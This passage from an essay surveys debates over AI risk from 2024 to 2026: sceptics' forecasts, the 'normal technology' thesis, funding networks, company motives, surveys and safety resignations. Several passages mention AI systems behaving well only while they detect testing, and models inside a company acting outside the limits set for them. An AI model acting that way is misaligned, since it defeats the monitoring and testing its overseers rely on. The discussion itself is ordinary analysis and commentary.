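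That is fast improvement, but none of the six models in the November test met the employee standard on a single task, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Two did reach the level of a hired contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt, had trouble picking out the findings that mattered, and preferred their own work to better work by people.

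METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its researchers did not consider one of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning needs a score. A computer can score a proof or a program immediately, but nobody can score the choice of a research question that quickly, because it may take years to learn whether it was a good one.

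OpenAI and Google have published figures on how well AI handles their own staff's work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared these figures with time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, for tasks on which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because the companies chose their tasks differently from METR, but a factor of 33 is large enough that even a large error would leave a gap. Naam argues that the gap is growing.

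Ten years ago sceptics said that neural networks could not reason. They now say that the models lack judgement, which is closer to Hubert Dreyfus's old argument that computers have no sense of what matters in a situation. This is a serious limitation, but a much narrower claim than the earlier one. The gap shrank by 17 percentage points in a month, so the new objection may not last either.

### AI as normal technology

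The most substantial recent sceptical argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it. Their argument does not depend on finding things AI cannot do, and they do not predict that progress in the laboratory will stop.

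"AI as Normal Technology" separates three stages: inventing new methods, making useful products from them, and changing how people and organisations work. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factory owners needed about forty years to get much benefit from electric motors, because replacing the steam engine achieved little until they had also redesigned the building and the jobs inside it. Where mistakes can do serious harm, as in hospitals, caution slows adoption further. A model that passes every medical exam might therefore change medicine quite slowly.

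Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument about danger on the same view. They argue that Bostrom's machine with a terrible goal can do harm only if someone gives it power, and they expect people to try such systems on small jobs first. A system that took instructions absurdly literally would fail at those jobs, long before anyone trusted it with something important. They would control AI much as engineers control other hazardous systems, by limiting its permissions, monitoring it and building in fail-safes. They would also rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse than try to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

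Critics could reply that a capable system might behave well in small jobs because it can tell that people are still testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem that researchers can study and solve. They may be right, but as of late 2026 no one has solved it, and the argument holds only if someone does so before people come to trust these systems.

Events since 2025 fit part of the thesis. AI has had no large effect on economic output or employment so far, as Todd acknowledges, despite its abilities in mathematics. But adoption has been faster than expected. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenues of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July.

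The thesis is most vulnerable at AI companies, because they can adopt a new tool the day it works. METR examined Anthropic in October 2026 and estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the gain. This summary comes from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects such acceleration to end very badly (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Outsiders cannot check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

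If AI speeds up its own development enough, slow adoption in hospitals and factories will offer little protection. But if judgement remains the bottleneck, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right for decades. Kapoor welcomed METR's tests of open-ended work and said he was not surprised that the models did poorly on them.

### Does being wrong about ability count against doubts about danger?

For a disaster to happen by some date, very capable machines must exist by then, and they must also escape control. So

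P(disaster by 2040) = P(AGI by 2040) × P(disaster, given AGI)

Suppose a sceptic once thought there was a 10% chance of AGI by 2040 and a 5% chance of disaster if it came, for an overall risk of 0.5%. After the proofs of 2026, the same sceptic might raise the first figure to 80%. The overall risk would then be 4%, eight times as high, even though he had not changed his mind about how dangerous AGI would be.

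How much the failed predictions matter therefore depends on why someone was calm. Andrew Ng's joke about overpopulation on Mars was an argument that the problem was far off, so evidence that it is closer weakens the argument directly. LeCun has always had a separate reason. He thinks that machines have no drive to dominate and that engineers will fix dangerous designs as they find them, and neither a proof of the Riemann hypothesis nor an A in labour economics bears on those claims. *AI as Normal Technology* also argues mostly about the second factor.

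Marcus signed the pause letter, although he is often listed with the people who dismiss the danger. He distrusts current AI because it is unreliable, and he thinks unreliable systems are a threat in the wrong hands. His failed predictions are not evidence for or against the risk sceptics' position.

Someone who has been confidently wrong about AI several times probably understands it less well than he thought, which is some reason to trust his other forecasts about it less, including the reassuring ones. The same applies to Yudkowsky, who warns about AI but once expected it to be superhuman by about 2010.

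### Mocked and still invited

To be a crank, a person must be shut out by institutions as well as mocked. Marcus has been mocked. A month after the essay about the wall, Sam Altman wished on Twitter for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". But in May 2023 Marcus testified at the same table as Altman at a United States Senate hearing on AI. By then GPT-4 had been out for two months and his forecast already looked bad. The senators still wanted to hear from him, presumably because he knew the technology and did not work for a company that sold it.

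Investors backed LeCun's new company after his table example had failed. In January 2026 the Los Angeles Times told readers to be thankful for Brooks in *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots* (Hiltzik, 2026), and printed his remark about dogs under his photograph. Caplan did nearly the opposite of what cranks do when he made his mistake in public, marked the exam himself and recorded the grade.

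Several of these predictions look foolish now, and Marcus's "pure fantasy" may be the worst, because he said it so late. But people went on answering the sceptics, hiring them and asking them to testify. Much of their standing came from earlier work, LeCun's on neural networks and Brooks's on robots, and that kind of standing evidently survives many mistakes. Less famous people may not be so protected. Nobody tracks doctoral students' predictions, but a student who told everyone in 2019 that language models were a waste of time would have lost a good deal by it.

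## 2024 to 2026: pushback, politics and public opinion

By the end of 2023, people who feared losing control of AI had prize-winning scientists and an international declaration on their side. Critics began to ask how an idea that most AI researchers had ignored for decades had become influential so quickly. They argued that a small network of donors had created the concern, that it advertised the power of AI companies' products, that it came from a disreputable ideology, and that it drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing.

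### The donors

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published by the news site Politico, Bordelon (2023) reported that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy was the main funder of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Bordelon wrote that the network was pushing the threat of an AI apocalypse to the top of the agenda, which might displace other worries and benefit AI companies with ties to the network. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

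The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that the Horizon Institute, which places such fellows, received $2.9 million in seed money from Open Philanthropy and $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, points to a fellow whom Open Philanthropy's programme placed with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich became one of the four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy over the next two years.

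Funding for AI safety has grown enormously. In 2015 Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes each had a budget of about $1 million a year, according to GiveWell. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running digest for people seeking grants, estimates that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave about $400 million for AI safety in 2025 and expected to give about $1 billion in 2026. The bulletin's figures for all funders add up to roughly $550 million in 2025, so Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three quarters. The bulletin's figures are rough guesses, and they count some money twice because funders give to one another.

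Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the AI safety community recruits people and produces knowledge through web forums, career advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They imagine a student who joins a campus society, reads *Superintelligence*, and takes a job building language models in the hope of reducing the danger. The student then realises that the community that influenced these decisions is also shaping what companies, journalists and officials think about AI. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites the study for the claims that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that a small group has an outsized influence on policy.

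These findings affect how much weight the field's agreement deserves. If ten people learned an argument from one book, work for organisations with one main donor and read one another's forecasts, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who reached the same view independently. Funding probably also explains why so many specialists in catastrophic risk were available when Congress became interested in 2023.

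But donors didn't start the concern about AI. Turing, Wiener and Good raised it without donors, and David Krueger was already worried when he went to Montreal, at a time when the whole subject received a few million dollars a year. Geoffrey Hinton and Douglas Hofstadter changed their minds because of what language models could do. The donors' opponents also had money. In 2025 investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favoured strict regulation.

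### The companies

An essay in Flux asked why the people who build and profit from AI lead the warnings about it. One reason it gave was that pointing to a hypothetical danger is much easier for them than dealing with immediate harms. A company that says its product might end the world also tells investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. In October 2023, Andrew Ng said that large companies were using fear of extinction to get rules that would burden their open-source competitors.

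Loi and colleagues argue that worrying about extinction costs an AI company nothing this year, whereas rules on discrimination or energy use would cost it money. They reason that if AI stays controllable, the company's profits are safe, and if AI escapes control and kills everyone, profits will no longer matter.

Fear of advanced AI is older than the companies accused of inventing it. I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion 45 years before DeepMind was founded. The fear mostly shaped the companies, since people who already held it helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, each hoping to build advanced AI more safely than someone else would. This history is awkward for the people who warned early, because their warnings helped to start the race they now want to stop.

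The 2023 statement on extinction, which the heads of three companies signed, also began outside the companies. Krueger, now a professor in Montreal, told Canadian members of parliament that he initiated it. He said that for most of his career extinction had been "a taboo topic" and that researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it.

A California bill offered a partial test of the companies' motives. In 2024 the state's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic asked for changes and then gave the amended bill lukewarm approval. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Companies that warned about extinction in order to invite regulation would have welcomed the bill. Their opposition fits much better with a weaker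 version of the complaint, that some companies are happy to talk about catastrophe as long as they aren't required to act on it.

### The ideology

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's AI ethics team until 2020, and the philosopher Émile Torres published the best-known argument of this kind in 2024. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of most of these movements hope that technology will remake human beings or spread intelligence through space, and longtermists give great weight to people in the far future.

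Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can test a system with a stated purpose, such as a program that reads X-rays, but can't properly test AGI because nobody can list everything it is supposed to do. They ask why so many companies nevertheless treat AGI as an obvious goal. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, summarises their answer. They trace the values behind the goal to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and argue that the movement's prejudices survive among people building AGI. They also argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the systems' makers avoid accountability.

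Some of the history is well documented. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society, and in 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had written in the 1990s. But the origins of an idea do not show whether it is true, and Wiener's bottle factory and Stuart Russell's coffee robot are examples that did not come from eugenics. The acronym also groups people who want AI to advance as fast as possible with people who want to ban it. Torres replies that the two groups' visions of the future are "more or less identical". That may be true of Bostrom and some accelerationists, who both hope for a universe full of digital minds, but not of Russell or Hinton.

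Gebru and Torres object mainly to the project of building AGI, and on that they are closer to the people they criticise than either side usually admits. Krueger told the Canadian parliamentarians that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". He concluded that nobody should build superintelligence now.

Loi and colleagues object to longtermist arithmetic. If the future could hold 10¹⁶ people, a project that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 10 billion lives on average. That is more than the number of people now alive, so by this reasoning the project would matter more than correcting any present injustice. Loi and colleagues reply that the probability is only a guess and that human rights cannot be included in such a calculation. They also think it neglects slower routes to disaster, in which abuses of rights weaken democracies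 until governments can no longer cooperate against any large threat.

These are good objections to longtermism, but fear of extinction does not depend on it. A 1% chance that AI kills everyone would mean an expected 80 million deaths among the 8 billion people alive today. The 1% is a guess, but anyone who accepts it can be alarmed without holding unusual ethical views.

### The distraction

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI posed risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, argued that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. That principle justifies paying some attention to the risk of extinction, but does not show that doing so has no downsides.

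Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant read five news items on AI's catastrophic dangers, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the items would differ only in content. Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause various outcomes and how serious each would be.

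Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Its effect on their view of present harms was less consistent:

- In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI slightly more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points.
- In the second, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. The result just missed significance once Hoes and Gilardi had corrected for the number of tests.
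- In the third and largest, the same measure moved 0.11 points the other way, too little to distinguish from chance.

In all groups, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. The experiments therefore do not consistently support the idea that fear of one kind of harm displaces fear of the other, at least in the minutes after reading five headlines.

But most of the critics were worried about institutions. Although a reader can fear two things at once, committees have limited time for hearings and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result does not cover agenda-setting, funding or regulators' attention. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave an example of what may be neglected. When told that harms such as chatbot addiction were already well known, she replied that she kept hearing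 people discuss "mass unemployment versus human extinction", according to Futurism's *Fear and Loathing*. Nobody seems to have measured how much work on present harms governments or foundations have given up because of fears about extinction.

### Paris and the "doomers"

In February 2025 France hosted the AI Action Summit, a successor to the Bletchley meeting. Bengio's international panel had just published the safety report that Britain had asked for at Bletchley, but the summit's organisers gave more prominence to investment. JD Vance, the new US vice-president, told the delegates, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." The United States and Britain did not sign the final declaration, and within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

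President Trump had already ordered officials to remove barriers to AI development. His allies in Congress tried to block state regulation of AI for ten years, but the Senate rejected the idea 99 to 1. In December 2025, Trump tried to do much the same by executive order. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes these policies and is very critical of them.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after Sam Altman promised something like a PhD-level expert in every subject. The launch had technical faults, OpenAI abruptly withdrew popular older models and then restored them, and many users were disappointed. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." His colleague Sriram Krishnan said the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "effectively proven wrong".

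MIT Technology Review's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* (December 2025) drew on interviews with 20 people who study or campaign for AI safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, called the two officials' posts "deranged and/or dishonest". Most of those interviewed thought dangerous systems were slightly further off than they had believed a year earlier, and some were relieved. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, stressed that over the longer term, common estimates of the time until AGI had shrunk from many decades to between a few years and 20 years. She thought that if AGI were possible even within 30 years, many people should be working on the problem.

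Russell said the case for concern "isn't about imminence". That is true of his argument and Bostrom's, but some of his allies had based their public case heavily on it. That August, in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), an article in The Atlantic, Max Tegmark had said that people were two years away from something they could lose control over. Anyone who gives timelines that short can expect critics to treat each disappointing product as a refutation.

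The officials were nevertheless too quick to conclude that the idea of imminent AGI had been disproved. A bungled launch was poor evidence about the next few years, and AI improved quickly in the year that followed. Whether AGI was imminent in 2025 is still an open question.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published their book in September 2025, a few weeks after the GPT-5 launch. Soares had told The Atlantic that there was no longer time to develop adequate safeguards and that the only thing left to do was raise the alarm.

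The book restates much of Bostrom's argument for the age of deep learning. Engineers adjust a modern AI's billions of weights until its behaviour scores well, but they do not write its goals, and nobody can read those goals from the weights. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provided energy, only for people to invent sweeteners with no calories. They expect a superintelligence's goals to be just as remote from its training, and expect it to take resources people need in order to achieve them. They propose an international treaty that would stop the development of more powerful systems and put large collections of AI chips under supervision.

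*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, became a bestseller, with endorsements from the actor Stephen Fry and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. Reviewers were divided. *New Scientist*'s reviewer wrote that AI was not going to kill everyone. The philosopher William MacAskill, who takes the danger seriously, was disappointed that the argument had changed so little in response to what researchers had learned about real systems. A common objection to the book's comparison between evolution and AI training is that evolution cannot inspect an animal's desires, while engineers can test a model throughout its training and correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a clever enough model will pass those tests whatever its goals are.

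The certainty in the title is the hardest part to defend. If a disaster requires five things to happen and each is 90% likely given the ones before, its probability is about 59%. To reach 95%, each step must be about 99% likely. Yudkowsky would answer that survival also requires many things to go right. That is a fair point about how to set up the calculation, but it does not justify the title's certainty.

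The book did get Yudkowsky and Soares a hearing in places where Yudkowsky once had little chance of one. In February 2026, Scott Aaronson, who used to keep his distance from Yudkowsky's ideas, hosted Soares for a talk and questions at the University of Texas, as he announced on his blog (Aaronson, 2026).

### The resignations of 2026

People had been leaving AI companies over safety for years. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected the refusal to cost him most of his family's wealth. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that the world was in peril. NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* called the letter cryptic.

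Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September drew more attention than any before it. He had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, most recently on pretraining. He wrote on X that the companies were "gambling with our lives", and that their systems would soon "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). A day later his announcement had more than 115 million views, though far fewer people can have read it carefully.

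Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out that others had said much the same before Coxon. Several differences may have helped his warning spread. He wrote plainly, and he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain by "juicing up" the company's value. This made it hard to call his warning an advertisement. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he thought current models were low-risk.

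Earlier news may also have prepared people for the story. In July Anthropic had disclosed several cybersecurity incidents involving its models. On 2 September Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that his answers about the incidents were insufficient. He asked how often in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside the limits set for it. By then a congressman could ask about AI escaping control in a letter that included dates and requests for logs. All these explanations are plausible, but no one has shown which of them mattered.

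More departures followed. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. On 8 October Bengio urged everyone who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. Following his advice would remove the people most likely to notice a danger and object to it. But if they stay, their reputations help the companies look responsible, and their work may speed up development of the systems they fear.

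### Elections and governments

AI was a new and prominent subject in the US midterm elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, on electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and on children's use of chatbots. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged that AI had decided few contests beyond some local races and ballot measures, but found that the industry's campaign groups had done badly and the pro-safety ones well. It thought strong legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

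Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) had anticipated the candidates' choice of subjects. They used message tests to argue that warnings about extinction had not produced lasting public action, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect the danger with their own lives. Concern rose more when messages described lost jobs, damaged relationships or poor mental health. If they are right, the critics had the problem partly backwards, since fear of extinction may depend on present harms for political attention.

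Two leaders did focus on control itself. On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI's risks. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Good's intelligence explosion was now an official concern of a government that had declined to sign the Paris declaration less than two years earlier. Burnham plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an agreement on oversight and on reporting incidents, but neither his proposal nor Guterres's is binding yet.

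### What the public thinks

Polls about AI measure at least three different things: general unease, worry about jobs, and fear that AI will destroy humanity. Pollsters have rarely asked a question in the same words for long, so each trend rests on a few surveys.

Monmouth University asked Americans in 2015 and again in January 2023 how worried they were that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The Pew Research Center asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Gallup asks American workers whether they worry that technology will make their own jobs obsolete.

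| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Unease: more concerned than excited (Pew) | 37% (2021) | 50% (2025) |
| Jobs: worried about own job becoming obsolete (Gallup) | 15% (2021) | 22% (2023) |
| Extinction: very or somewhat worried (Monmouth) | 44% (2015) | 55% (2023) |

Nearly all the increase in Pew's series came after ChatGPT appeared, when the figure rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. It then stayed about level. Monmouth's two surveys are too far apart to show when fear of extinction grew, but they show that it was already common in 2015, when the famous warnings were recent and hardly anyone had used a capable AI system.

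Gallup's question in the table is about a person's own job, so the table does not show that more Americans fear extinction than unemployment. When Gallup and Bentley University asked about the country as a whole, 75% of Americans said in both 2023 and 2024 that AI would reduce the number of jobs. In a 2016 British survey, too, more people expected AI and robots to mean fewer jobs within ten years (60%) than thought AI threatened humanity's long-term survival (36%). People also readily tell pollsters they are "somewhat worried" about things they seldom think about. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated several dangers side by side and judged existential ones less likely than present harms.

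In October 2026 a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast. That answer is politically useful because people can give it for different reasons. Someone who fears losing an accounting job and someone who fears extinction both want slower development, though they may want quite different laws.

The public's unease about AI did not simply come from experts. Brauner and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate short descriptions of possible developments, from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". The experts generally thought the developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging a development's overall value.

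Anthropic surveyed its own staff and American adults in August 2026 and reported a related gap in October. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly over how fast it would improve. Anthropic's staff had just watched that improvement from inside the company, but they also had careers and often shares that depended on it. The question was about AI's ability, so the answers don't show which group was more afraid.

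### Who has standing now

Elon Musk still gets attention whenever he warns about AI, but he is now a developer of it as well as a worried donor. He incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in March 2023, about two weeks before the Future of Life Institute published the letter he signed calling for a pause. In 2024 he supported SB 1047, which would have applied to xAI too. Yet in July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler on X, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called the company's approach to safety reckless or irresponsible. His rocket company, SpaceX, has since taken over xAI and now runs Colossus 2 in Tennessee, one of the largest AI data centres in the world. Musk's defenders can say he joined a race he couldn't stop, though critics can reply that every competitor gives that reason.

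Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis know more than almost anyone about what the next systems will do, and governments have to consult them because they decide what gets built. But they also raise money on the promise of those systems, so people who distrust them can read the same sentence about extinction as a confession or a sales pitch, and no wording will settle the matter. Outsiders learn more from financial sacrifices than from statements, which is partly why Coxon's abandoned shares impressed people.

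Departing staff have inside knowledge and less to gain, but some know only one part of a large company, and outsiders often cannot check what they say. Coxon could speak with authority about how Anthropic trained its models, but his predictions about superhuman systems were forecasts like anyone else's. Hubinger's reply added to Coxon's standing because Hubinger was in charge of the relevant research and still worked at the company.

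Hinton and Bengio are in the strongest position to be taken seriously because they have won the field's highest prizes and have no product to sell, though Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, remains unconvinced. Hinton told MIT Technology Review that the biggest recent change was that "people who are hard to dismiss" were calling AI dangerous. He gave the example of Eric Schmidt, who had travelled with him to China to explain the danger to the Communist Party's secretary in Shanghai. Schmidt is known as an executive and investor rather than an AI researcher, which critics had considered reason enough to dismiss Musk ten years earlier.
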